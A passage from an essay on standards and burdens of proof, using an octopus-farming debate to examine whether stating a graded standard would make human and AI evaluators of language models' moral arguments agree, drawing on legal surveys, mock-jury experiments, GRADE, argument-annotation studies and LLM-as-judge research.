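One can pass the test by arguing, for example, that evolution may have adapted the quantity to our environment, or that the change itself may be expensive or risky. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with the answers about expense and risk. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will make everyone less intelligent, and a gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would presumably accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear,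 so intelligence will rise above its original level unless we prevent it. If we wouldn't add new poison to the water to stop this, it is hard to maintain that the higher level would be bad in itself. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, once status quo bias is removed, the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement, which judges it by its results, is very strong.

In the octopus dispute, suppose the law allows farms to produce 1,000 tonnes a year, and an official opposes reducing the limit to 500. Under the test, we ask him about raising it to 1,500 instead. If he opposes that too, he could justify the present limit by explaining that a lower one would close existing farms, while a higher one would require more inspectors than the country has. An official who wants to raise the limit needs no such explanation, because he doesn't think the present level is best. The test therefore doesn't show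 which direction is right, and someone with no sympathy for octopuses can pass it easily. It also doesn't apply directly to a choice between banning and allowing farms, which has no opposite direction to consider.

The test applies to people who believe a change would be bad. An official could say instead that nobody has shown either 500 or 1,500 to be better than 1,000, and that he will keep the present limit until somebody does. He isn't claiming that 1,000 is a local optimum, so nobody can accuse him of holding an implausible belief about it. But he is relying on a presumption in favor of the present limit, and he has to justify that presumption, for instance by the cost of changing the rules.

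### The presumption in favour of common moral belief

Every moral argument needs a premise that nobody has argued for, and a conviction most people share after thinking about it seems a better starting point than one philosopher's theory. In 1930, W. D. Ross compared such convictions to the observations a scientific theory has to explain. If an argument concludes that it is fine to torture people for fun, we can be confident that one of its premises is false before we know which.

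Bostrom and Ord agree that intuitive judgments are often all we have to go on, but warn that these judgments are prone to bias. People learn much of their morality from the same families, schools and religions, so widespread agreement on a moral belief is weaker evidence for it than if everyone had reached it independently.

A more troubling objection is that common beliefs often favour the people who hold them. Slavery was widely accepted for much of history, and the people it harmed most had little influence over common belief. Octopuses have no influence over it at all. One could respond by weakening the presumption in favour of common beliefs, so that a general doubt about morality would not override it but a specific reason to distrust the belief would, such as evidence that people defend a practice because they profit from it.

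Even a weak presumption has to be in favor of a particular belief. Many people think it is wrong to make an animal suffer severely for a trivial reason, and many also think it is acceptable to farm animals for food. Presuming the first belief puts the burden of proof on supporters of octopus farming, while presuming the second puts it on supporters of a ban. The two beliefs may be equally common, and are often held by the same person.

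### When the reasons are evenly balanced

Suppose an evaluator gives the argument for a ban and the argument against it a weight of 0.5 each. In Carneades, neither "governments should ban octopus farming" nor "governments should not ban octopus farming" would then meet the preponderance standard, so the result depends entirely on the default.

| Default | Who has to meet the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
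| People may do what nobody has shown to be wrong | Supporters of a ban | No ban |
| Existing practice, where octopus farming is legal | Supporters of a ban | No ban |
| Existing practice, where it is already illegal | Opponents of a ban | Ban |
| The common belief that people may farm animals for food | Supporters of a ban | No ban |
| The common belief that severe suffering needs a serious reason | Opponents of a ban | Ban |

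With a higher standard, the default can matter even without a tie. Suppose the weights are 0.65 for a ban and 0.45 against. Under the preponderance standard, the case for a ban succeeds whoever has the burden. If the standard requires a lead of more than 0.3, neither side meets it, and the default stands even though the case for a ban is ahead by 0.2. Someone who asks for a high standard and also gives the burden to her opponents therefore gains two advantages and should justify both.

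The evaluator should also check that she hasn't counted a reason twice. Farmers' freedom is already one of the reasons against the ban. If she then uses a presumption of liberty to break the tie, she counts that freedom again, unless the presumption has some other basis, such as the difficulty of reversing a ban once farms have closed.

Policymakers can follow the advice to choose the policy with the best reasons behind it only when one policy has better reasons than the others. If the reasons for allowing octopus farming and for forbidding it are equally strong, or incommensurate in Raz's sense, a government still has to do one or the other. An evaluator who is only judging the language model's text does not have to choose. She can report that the arguments don't settle the question, and say which default would then lead to a ban.

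## Do people agree more when the standard is stated?

Stating a standard can create disagreement as well as remove it. Suppose two jurors hear the same evidence, and Anna puts the probability of guilt at 0.8 while Ben puts it at 0.65. If Anna would convict above 0.75 and Ben above 0.6, they both vote guilty. If the judge then tells them to convict only above 0.7, Anna still votes guilty but Ben votes to acquit, because the shared standard falls between their estimates. Only experiments can show whether stating a standard creates disagreement more often than it removes it.

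Those experiments have to test whether fewer people accept a claim when the stated standard is stricter, as intended. They also have to test whether stating a standard makes people who judge the same case agree more. A standard can have the first effect without the second. If 90 out of 100 jurors find for the plaintiff on a preponderance of the evidence, two jurors picked at random will agree about 82 per cent of the time. If a stricter standard reduces the 90 to 50, it has worked as intended, but two jurors will now agree only about half the time.

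Most of the evidence comes from law, and it concerns questions of fact, such as whether a defendant committed a crime.

### What judges think the standards mean

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared American judges, jurors and students. In a postal survey, about 350 trial judges said how likely it must be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. Their answers averaged 8.9 out of 10, but 106 judges wanted 10 out of 10, which hardly any real evidence could provide, and 108 would have convicted at 8 or less.

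Judges agreed more about preponderance of the evidence. More than half chose 5.5, the lowest point on the scale above an even chance, although ten judges again chose 10.

The jurors were 69 people on jury duty in Illinois who listened to a recording of a murder trial, deliberated in groups of six, and then answered the same questions as the judges. On average they required 7.9 out of 10 for a criminal conviction and 7.7 for a preponderance of the evidence, so they barely distinguished the two standards. The murder case may have made them answer the civil question too strictly. But 88 students who followed the same procedure averaged 8.9 and 7.6, so the case didn't stop everyone from distinguishing the standards.

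An American appeal court later relied on this survey. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes the case, in which a woman identified a teenager as one of the people who had robbed her and rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. The court reversed the finding of guilt by two votes to one. The majority said that very few judges, if any, would think a probability of 80 per cent enough, and that all of them would reject 70 per cent. Simon and Mahan's table doesn't support this, since 31 per cent of the judges would have convicted at 80 per cent or less, and 8 per cent at 70 per cent or less. The witness's confidence also isn't the same as the probability of guilt, because confident witnesses are sometimes wrong.

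*Legal Standards By The Numbers* also reports a newer survey, conducted between 2007 and 2012, in which 124 judges at training conferences put percentages on six standards. Judges apply three of the six before a trial, for example when they decide whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. The standard deviation in the table is roughly the distance between a typical answer and the average.

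| Standard | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion (to stop or frisk someone) | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause (to arrest or search) | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability (to detain someone before trial) | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 |

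The average for beyond reasonable doubt has hardly changed in forty years. C.M.A. McCauliff's 1982 survey of 195 federal judges put it at 90.3 per cent. The spread of judges' answers varies much more from one standard to another. Preponderance and substantial probability had almost the same average, but answers for substantial probability were about three times as spread out. One likely reason is that courts explain preponderance as "more likely than not", which is easy to turn into a number. By contrast, the US Supreme Court has said that probable cause can't be defined precisely or expressed as a percentage.

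That comparison is only suggestive, because the two standards differ in other ways. Judges apply preponderance in most civil cases, so they may be more used to it.

People's figures for different standards can also overlap. In the Eastern District of New York's *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein had to decide how strongly the government must prove that a convicted man belonged to an organised crime family before this could lengthen his sentence. He asked the judges of his court what they thought the standards required. Nine of the ten gave figures for beyond reasonable doubt, ranging from 76 to 95 per cent. The judge who gave 95 also wanted more than 80 per cent for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, a stricter version of the intermediate standard. He would therefore have required more proof to lengthen a sentence than the colleague at 76 per cent required to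 convict. Another judge put the intermediate standard at 90 per cent and the criminal standard at 85, which reverses their legal order.

These surveys show that trained judges who know a standard by name can still disagree about what it requires. They don't show whether the judges would disagree more without it, because none of the surveys compared people who had a standard with people who had none.

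### Words and numbers

In *Addington*, Chief Justice Burger had noted the lack of studies comparing all three main standards. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published one in 1985. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the legal wording of the burden of proof had no effect on student mock jurors' verdicts. When the instructions instead gave a figure of 51, 71 or 91 per cent, higher figures made it harder for the side with the burden to win, as they should.

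Kagehiro reviewed this research in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990). When the standard was defined in numbers, with or without the legal wording, plaintiffs won less often as it became stricter. Definitions in words alone did not have this effect. She attributes the difference to the scale, since everyone knows that percentages run from 0 to 100 and can see where 71 lies, while someone who reads only "clear and convincing" has to guess what lies above and below it.

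This is good evidence that stating the standard as a number shifts verdicts in the intended direction. But everyone in the comparison had some standard, so it tests how to state a standard, not whether to state one. A number also fixes only the threshold, so jurors who all know they need 71 per cent may still estimate the strength of the evidence anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent. When David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 people what such phrases meant, respondents put "very likely" between 65 and 75 per cent. The panel had published its definition, but readers used their own. Budescu and colleagues found that people understood the phrases best when they saw the numbers alongside them.

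Asking people for a number may also affect their verdicts. Before their jurors deliberated, Simon and Mahan asked half of them for a verdict first and the other half for the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Of the 37 who gave a verdict first, 51 per cent voted guilty, compared with 38 per cent of the 32 who gave a probability first. These groups are small, and about four more guilty votes in the second group would have closed the gap. However, the students showed the same pattern, with 20 per cent voting guilty when they gave a verdict first and 9 per cent when they gave a probability first. Simon and Mahan had not expected this, and suggest that people become more cautious when they have to express a belief as a probability. If so, asking for a number changes the standard people apply as well as revealing it.

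Judges have mostly resisted stating standards of proof as numbers. More than 90 per cent of those in Simon and Mahan's survey wanted to keep the existing system. They said that jurors understood the instructions and applied them as intended, but the jurors' answers about the civil standard suggest otherwise.

### Definitions compared with no definition

A few experiments come closer to the question, in which some participants received a definition of reasonable doubt and others received only the phrase. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is already a standard, so these experiments compare an explained standard with one that people have to interpret for themselves.

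In 1976, Norbert Kerr and colleagues had 645 students judge a simulated rape trial. Some were told that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt, others that it was a substantial doubt, and the rest received no definition. The "any doubt" group set the highest standard for conviction and was the least likely to convict. Kerr and colleagues also found that the students varied widely in how they understood reasonable doubt, which led to more hung juries.

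In 1996, Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick tested four American definitions of reasonable doubt on 480 adults in six-person juries, using a murder case with either weak or strong evidence. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson summarise the results in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*. Jurors set the strictest standard when the judge told them they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt. Some definitions, though, led to a laxer standard than having none. With weak evidence, jurors without a definition had the laxest standard before they deliberated, but afterwards the laxest were those whose definition mentioned a belief that does not waver or vacillate. With strong evidence, the laxest were those whose definition used the phrase "moral certainty".

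In a 1999 experiment by Chantelle Koch and Dennis Devine, however, participants voted guilty more often under "firmly convinced" than when nobody defined the standard. The definition seems to have made jurors more willing to convict in this experiment but stricter in the other. Both experiments used mock jurors and invented or simulated cases, so the difference could come from the cases. Jurors without a definition may also have started out stricter in one experiment than in the other.

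One of the experiments that Dhami and colleagues review measured how much people disagreed. In 2014 the same three researchers compared "firmly convinced" with "sure", the instruction that British judges use, and with no definition. People disagreed with each other more when the instruction was "sure" than when they had no definition. Neither instruction narrowed the range of probabilities that each person would accept as a meaning of the phrase.

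A definition may not help, because it can replace one vague phrase with another. A reader who is unsure how much doubt is reasonable may be just as unsure what "firmly convinced" means. Training doesn't necessarily help either. In 2005, Harry Saunders taught 130 business professionals about probability and then asked them what reasonable doubt meant. Their answers ranged from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

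When a standard is undefined, jurors can also misunderstand which side has to meet it. Wyoming does not define reasonable doubt for its jurors. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites interviews with real jurors, nearly a third of whom thought that once the state had put forward some evidence, the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence. They had confused the burden of production with the burden of persuasion. Stating the standard as a percentage would not have corrected them, because they would still have been wrong about who had to reach it.

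In a study of American trials in the 1950s, described in *Judge Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that a jury had heard. They found substantial agreement between judges and juries. When the two disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and Kalven and Zeisel thought different interpretations of reasonable doubt were partly responsible. But judge and jury had the same official standard in every case, and much of their agreement may have come from evidence clear enough to lead to the same verdict under any standard.

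### "Proof" and "doubt"

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal, according to an experiment by Dhami and colleagues with 200 adults at a pharmaceutical company in Britain. They compared two explanations that American courts use. One describes proof that would make a reasonable person *willing to act* in the most important affairs of life, and the other describes doubt that would make such a person *hesitate to act*. Fifty people read each version, and two more groups of fifty read versions with the words swapped.

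People put the standard at 89 per cent on average (standard deviation 8) when the wording included "proof" and "willing", and at 40 per cent (standard deviation 28) when it included "doubt" and "hesitate". Dhami and colleagues conclude that the second wording lowers the standard and may lead to more wrongful convictions, although American courts have generally preferred it.

Answers clearly varied more in the second group, but the averages are hard to compare because the groups answered different questions. The first group said how much *proof* would make them willing to find someone guilty, while the second said how much *doubt* would make them hesitate. Someone who hesitates at 10 per cent doubt has a very strict standard, but her answer counts as 10 on a scale where a strict juror should score about 90. Others may have assumed the question was about proof and answered 90. A mixture of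 these two readings would produce a low average and a large spread even if everyone had the same standard in mind.

A second method gave a smaller difference. Participants rated how well each percentage from 0 to 100 could stand in for the phrase, and their best match averaged 95 per cent for the first wording and 79 for the second. One group again answered about proof and the other about doubt, so this method doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. The experiment also had no comparison group without a definition, and participants didn't decide a case. It shows that a badly worded standard can increase disagreement about the standard itself, but not whether a well-worded one would reduce disagreement about verdicts.

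### Correcting agreement for chance

Outside law, researchers often have several people rate the same items and measure how much the ratings agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same answer, but this can be misleading because two raters who call nearly every argument sufficient will agree most of the time, even if neither has read them.

Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 arguments, and each calls 80 of them sufficient. They agree on 84 arguments. If they had handed out their verdicts at random, both would have said "sufficient" for about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of the arguments, and both would have said "insufficient" for about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. They would have agreed on 68 per cent by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement above this level with the most that was possible:

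kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, where 0.84 is the observed agreement and 0.68 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each evaluator had called only 50 of the 100 arguments sufficient, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68.

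Correcting for chance agreement matters when testing a new standard. If the standard is so strict that hardly any argument meets it, evaluators will agree on a high percentage of arguments because they nearly always answer "insufficient". Kappa can still be low if they disagree about which few arguments pass.

### Grading medical evidence

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often have to decide how far to trust a body of research. Many use GRADE (Grades of Recommendation, Assessment, Development, and Evaluation), which more than 65 international organisations have adopted. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* explains that GRADE rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and raters lower it for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates. Evidence from observational studies starts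 at low, and raters can raise it, for instance if the effect is very large. Raters have to give a reason each time they lower the level.

GRADE describes how strong the evidence is, so it differs from a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence has to be. Its closest equivalent in Carneades would be a set of rules for choosing an argument's weight. GRADE is useful here because the legal surveys provide little information about whether people can agree on weights.

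Reem Mustafa and colleagues compared GRADE with unaided judgment in 2013. Their raters, who included students of research methods and members of the group that develops GRADE, assessed the evidence on 16 medical outcomes. Each rater first recorded an overall impression of the evidence and then went through GRADE's steps. In both groups, reliability was about 0.3 for the first impressions and about 0.7 with GRADE, where 1 is perfect agreement.

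This is the clearest sign that explicit criteria can bring people's judgments closer together. But everyone used GRADE second, after already thinking about each outcome once, and a second look might have increased agreement even without GRADE. The raters had also completed two training exercises, so people who use the criteria without training may agree less.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) reported less encouraging results in *From the Trenches*. Two reviewers independently applied GRADE to three systematic reviews, which covered 48, 66 and 75 studies. Their agreement on the overall level was moderate at best, and they agreed poorly about whether results were precise enough. To judge precision, they needed to know how large an effect would change what a doctor does. GRADE listed what to consider but left them to set this threshold, which was often unclear.

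Raters who use GRADE also have an advantage over moral evaluators. They can look up how many patients a trial included or whether its researchers knew who received the drug, but nobody can look up how much a fisherman's livelihood counts against an octopus's suffering.

### Rating written arguments

Computer scientists have tested the sufficiency criterion from informal logic on real texts. In *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (2017), Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych wrote guidelines for deciding whether an argument's premises give enough evidence for its claim. Three people used the guidelines to label 433 arguments from student essays as sufficient or insufficient. They agreed about 91 per cent of the time, which gives a score of about 0.77 after correction for chance.

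That agreement is high for a judgment that Johnson thought theorists had neglected. It also extends beyond questions of fact, because student essays often argue about what people or governments should do. But the labels concern whether the writer has supplied enough evidence, and raters can often spot a sweeping claim based on a single anecdote without having to weigh any values. The octopus argument is harder to judge because readers may disagree about how much the suffering matters even if the evidence is adequate.

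Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues asked for finer judgments in the same year, in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. Three annotators rated 320 arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on fifteen qualities. These included local sufficiency, which is whether the premises give enough support for the conclusion, and global sufficiency, which is whether the argument deals adequately with the objections one would expect. The annotators agreed much less on both than Stab and Gurevych's had.

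The two results don't necessarily conflict. Annotators can agree more easily on two labels than on three, and short posts from a debate website leave more unsaid than essays do. Annotators judging global sufficiency also have to think of the objections themselves, so two may rate the same argument differently because only one has noticed a serious reply. Walton and Gordon's definition creates this difficulty when nobody has written down the opposing arguments.

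Neither project had a group that rated the same arguments without guidelines, so Stab and Gurevych's raters might have agreed nearly as well if someone had just asked them whether each argument was good enough. The guidelines helped the raters apply the standard of "enough", but gave them nothing like a choice between preponderance and clear and convincing evidence.

Stab and Gurevych also trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels. It was right for 84 per cent of the arguments, whereas always answering "sufficient" would have been right for about 66 per cent. The network learned to imitate one group's judgments, including whatever threshold those people had in mind, so labels from a stricter group would have produced a stricter network.

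Later systems in which language models score arguments, such as Freedman and colleagues', don't fill this gap, because their designers tested the final answers. A system can pass such a test even if its model rates an argument's strength at 0.9 when another model would rate it at 0.5, as long as both scores put the result on the same side of the cut-off.

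## Would a graded standard make evaluators of AI moral arguments agree?

Researchers who test how well language models argue about morality usually check which considerations an argument covers, or ask people whether they prefer it to someone else's. They rarely ask whether the argument gives enough support for its conclusion.

*MoReBench* (2025) checks the considerations in responses to 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in total. Each criterion describes one thing a response should do or avoid, and its author weights it from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the weights determine the score.

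To check this method, two experts independently judged which criteria three models' responses met in 100 of the dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.75, about the same as Stab and Gurevych's raters achieved when labelling student essays. But the experts only had to judge whether a text does a particular thing, such as mention the friend's feelings. The expert who reviewed each list of criteria could edit it but didn't write a separate one independently, so the kappa doesn't show whether experts agree about which considerations matter or how much.

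*MoReBench* also tested whether its criteria favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one option and another group did the same for the other option. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the criteria don't favour either side, but it also means that a high score can't show that a conclusion has enough support, since an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion scores about the same.

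The scores also depend on how the experts worded their criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44 per cent of the criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that they should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A response that scored 60 under the original criteria could therefore fail a pass mark of 70 but pass under the rewritten ones.

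Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write criteria themselves. Lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the criteria in the human lists, while their ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have more moral knowledge than appears in their answers. That may be right, but lists from four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, so almost any long list of plausible considerations may score well. The lists also don't show how the models would weigh the items.

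Danica Dillion and colleagues asked people to rate moral explanations and advice from AI and from humans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. Another 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o higher on almost every measure, but there was no significant difference on nuance.

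The Decoder reports average ratings, and an average can favour GPT-4o even if the raters disagree about most of the dilemmas. A similar comparison gives some idea of how much they might disagree. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed advice from GPT-4 and Appiah to ethics experts, business students and people recruited online, without telling them which was which. Those who had to choose preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. If every choice had a 57 per cent chance of going to GPT-4, whatever the dilemma, two raters would agree only about 51 per cent of the time. (They would agree more often if some dilemmas clearly favoured one adviser.)

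Knowing who wrote the advice also affected which advice people preferred. In a later experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's advice when they knew its source, compared with 46.3 per cent when they didn't. This cause of disagreement, at least, is easy to remove by not telling evaluators whether a person or an AI system wrote the argument.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole approach, saying it is wrong to assume that crowd workers who read an answer quickly are more reliable than Appiah, who thought about it for a long time. Even careful raters would only judge which advice is better, and the better of two arguments may still not give enough support for its conclusion.

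### Language models as evaluators

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested a small and a larger language model as judges of argument quality. Each model compared 15,000 pairs of arguments, reading every pair in both orders. When a model chose the same argument both times, it agreed with human raters about 80 per cent of the time. It agreed at least 93 per cent of the time where people strongly preferred one argument, but only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, where they had little or no preference. Reversing the order of these close pairs changed the smaller model's choice 35 per cent of the time and the larger model's 17 per cent of the time.

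De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also used the debate-website arguments that Wachsmuth's three expert annotators had rated. The larger model's ratings correlated with each annotator's at 0.45 to 0.47, and the annotators' ratings correlated with each other's at 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The model therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves, though in neither case was the agreement very good.

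Models may agree less with people when the question is more subjective. In one comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers. The correlation between models and people was 0.42 for answer quality, close to the 0.47 among the people, but only 0.21 and 0.24 for two subjective qualities. According to the paper, models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. If five AI evaluators all call a moral argument sufficient, their agreement may therefore be little better evidence than one evaluator's verdict.

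Even when people and models reach the same verdict, they may have different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often matched the majority of people on the verdict but gave different weight to reasons such as harm, promises and what somebody deserves. Such evaluators could agree about octopus farming but disagree about the next argument they read.

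Some researchers have asked models to apply a legal standard. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors for a teenager accused of helping to commit a robbery. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was torn. After a discussion, all three found him not guilty because the prosecution hadn't proved that he shared the robber's intent. They had the same standard throughout, so their agreement came from the discussion rather than the standard. A single case can't show whether ChatGPT recognised a mistake or just gave way to the others.

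*PROSE* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which a model reads four versions of each criminal case. The first contains all the facts that support the charge, the second leaves out inessential facts, the third leaves out decisive ones, and the fourth contains only the accusation. The model should find the charge established only in the first two. Because the second version is also shortened, a model can't do well just by treating short descriptions as weak cases. Such a test would be harder to build for moral arguments, because people disagree about which facts are decisive.

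### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two evaluators read the language model's argument for banning octopus farming, and only one thinks it gives enough support. They may disagree about the premises, the weights, the standard of proof or the burden of persuasion.

If one evaluator doubts that octopuses can suffer, the argument is not applicable for her, and the case for a ban fails every standard. No choice of standard will make the two evaluators agree, so they should look at the research on octopuses.

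Two evaluators who accept the same premises may still weigh them differently, for example because one cares more about farmers' livelihoods. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that ignored this problem. A medical ethicist trained the program by scoring how strongly four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, applied in each case. The program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one of them would say.

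Even if the evaluators also use the same weights, they may have different standards in mind. Stating a standard can remove this disagreement, but not the other three.

Evaluators can agree on all of this and still disagree about which side bears the burden of proof. If neither side meets the standard, an evaluator who puts the burden on supporters of a ban will conclude that there should be no ban, and one who puts it on opponents will conclude that there should be one.

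### What one shared standard can settle

Three evaluators, Amina, Bruno and Clara, use the thresholds from the earlier Carneades example. Clear and convincing evidence requires a supporting weight that is above 0.6 and exceeds the opposing weight by more than 0.3. Proof beyond reasonable doubt also requires an opposing weight below 0.3.

Suppose first that all three also use the weights from that example, 0.75 for a ban and 0.35 against, but nobody has told them which standard to use. Amina applies preponderance of the evidence and Bruno applies clear and convincing evidence, so both answer yes. Clara applies beyond reasonable doubt and answers no. Giving all three the same standard would make them agree. They would all answer yes under preponderance or clear and convincing evidence, and no under beyond reasonable doubt.

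Now suppose they share a standard but weigh the arguments differently.

| Standard | Amina (0.75 for, 0.35 against) | Bruno (0.55 for, 0.50 against) | Clara (0.45 for, 0.60 against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Met | Met | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Met | Met | Not met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Not met | Not met | Not met |

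The three evaluators agree completely under the weakest and strictest standards, and disagree under the two in between. Either extreme would therefore secure agreement, but neither would be much use, because the arguments for and against a ban both meet the scintilla standard, and one moderate objection is enough to prevent proof beyond reasonable doubt. A government deciding whether to ban octopus farming will probably want one of the standards on which the evaluators disagree.

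How much a stated standard helps therefore depends on the source of the disagreement. People who disagree about a crime can look for better evidence, but there may be no better evidence for Amina and Clara to find.

### Reporting the highest standard met

The evaluators could instead report the highest standard that the case for a ban meets. When they all had weights of 0.75 and 0.35, they would all have reported "clear and convincing evidence", showing that they agreed about the argument even though their yes-or-no answers differed. Nobody would have needed to choose a standard for them.

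Because their weights differ, Amina would report clear and convincing evidence, Bruno preponderance and Clara a scintilla. A case that meets a stricter standard also meets the weaker ones, so a reader can work out from these reports how each evaluator would answer under any of the four standards. Dialectical validity is left off the scale because it doesn't fit this pattern. A newspaper might publish the argument if it meets preponderance, while a government might require clear and convincing evidence before banning something, and both could use the same reports.

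Grading the opposite claim too would help. Bruno would say that "governments should not ban octopus farming" meets only the scintilla standard, while Clara would say it meets preponderance. Anyone who requires clear and convincing evidence can then see that neither side has enough support by Bruno's grades or by Clara's, so the burden of persuasion decides the result.

Grades can make agreement look worse. Under preponderance, Amina and Bruno both answer yes, but when all three evaluators report grades, no two give the same answer. Researchers who test a graded standard should therefore measure how far apart the answers are, as well as how often they match. They can use weighted kappa, which treats neighbouring grades as a smaller disagreement than distant ones.

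The cut-offs between grades can also exaggerate small differences. If two evaluators both give the argument against a ban a weight of 0.35, one who gives the argument for it 0.66 reports clear and convincing evidence, while one who gives it 0.64 reports a preponderance of the evidence. Two people with quite different weights can also report the same grade, so it is worth asking for the weights too.

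AI evaluators may not use the middle of the scale when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked language models to judge factual claims and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. In one condition, the models first listed the evidence on each side. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 claims when the correct answer was that the evidence conflicted, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same error on 33 claims, and for 23 of them its list included such evidence. A model with this habit might report that a moral argument is beyond reasonable doubt immediately after listing a serious objection to it. Carneades calculates the grade from the weights, so the model wouldn't choose the grade itself, but it could still give the objection too little weight.

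### Acceptable to some audiences or to all

Amina and Clara's disagreement may be permanent if they have different values. In 2003 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a model of such disagreements in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument fails for an audience that ranks the argument's value above the attacking argument's value. He calls an argument subjectively acceptable if at least one audience would accept it, and objectively acceptable if every audience would, however it ranks the values, though the conclusion may still be false.

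In the octopus dispute, the argument for a ban promotes animal welfare and the argument against it promotes people's livelihoods, and each attacks the other. Audiences that rank animal welfare higher accept the argument for a ban, and those that rank livelihoods higher reject it. But if somebody proved that a farming method avoids the distress, the argument for a ban would fail for every audience, since Bench-Capon doesn't let audiences reject a fact just because they dislike it.

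Carneades uses weights instead of rankings, but we can ask the same question about Amina, Bruno and Clara. All three accept that there is a scintilla of evidence for a ban. Some think the case meets the preponderance standard or the clear and convincing evidence standard, but none thinks it is proven beyond reasonable doubt.

One could require an argument to meet the chosen standard for every audience before calling it sufficient. This would protect people from having others' values imposed on them and stop a developer from choosing the one AI evaluator that agrees with its product. It would also be very demanding. If ten evaluators each had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting an argument, all ten would accept it only about 35 per cent of the time.

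Requiring unanimity also means that the default decides the outcome when evaluators disagree. Under preponderance, Clara blocks the case for a ban, while Amina and Bruno block the case against it, so whichever side doesn't have the burden of persuasion gets its way. Whoever set the default therefore imposes their values on the others, which the unanimity rule was meant to prevent.

The most serious problem with requiring unanimity is that it harms those whom some audience doesn't care about. An audience that gives no weight to octopus suffering could veto every argument for protecting octopuses. Counting only reasonable audiences probably wouldn't solve this, because people who disagree about octopuses will probably also disagree about whether it is reasonable to ignore octopus suffering. A two-thirds majority, like the one that Scottish juries now need, is easier to meet and would let Amina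 and Bruno outvote Clara, but outvoting her doesn't show that her weights are wrong.

### Are the numbers too precise?

One might object that nobody can tell whether an argument about octopuses deserves a weight of 0.59 or 0.61, so it is absurd for a verdict to depend on the difference. American courts have raised similar objections. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the decision, calling reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warning that numbers might lower the standard and confuse jurors.

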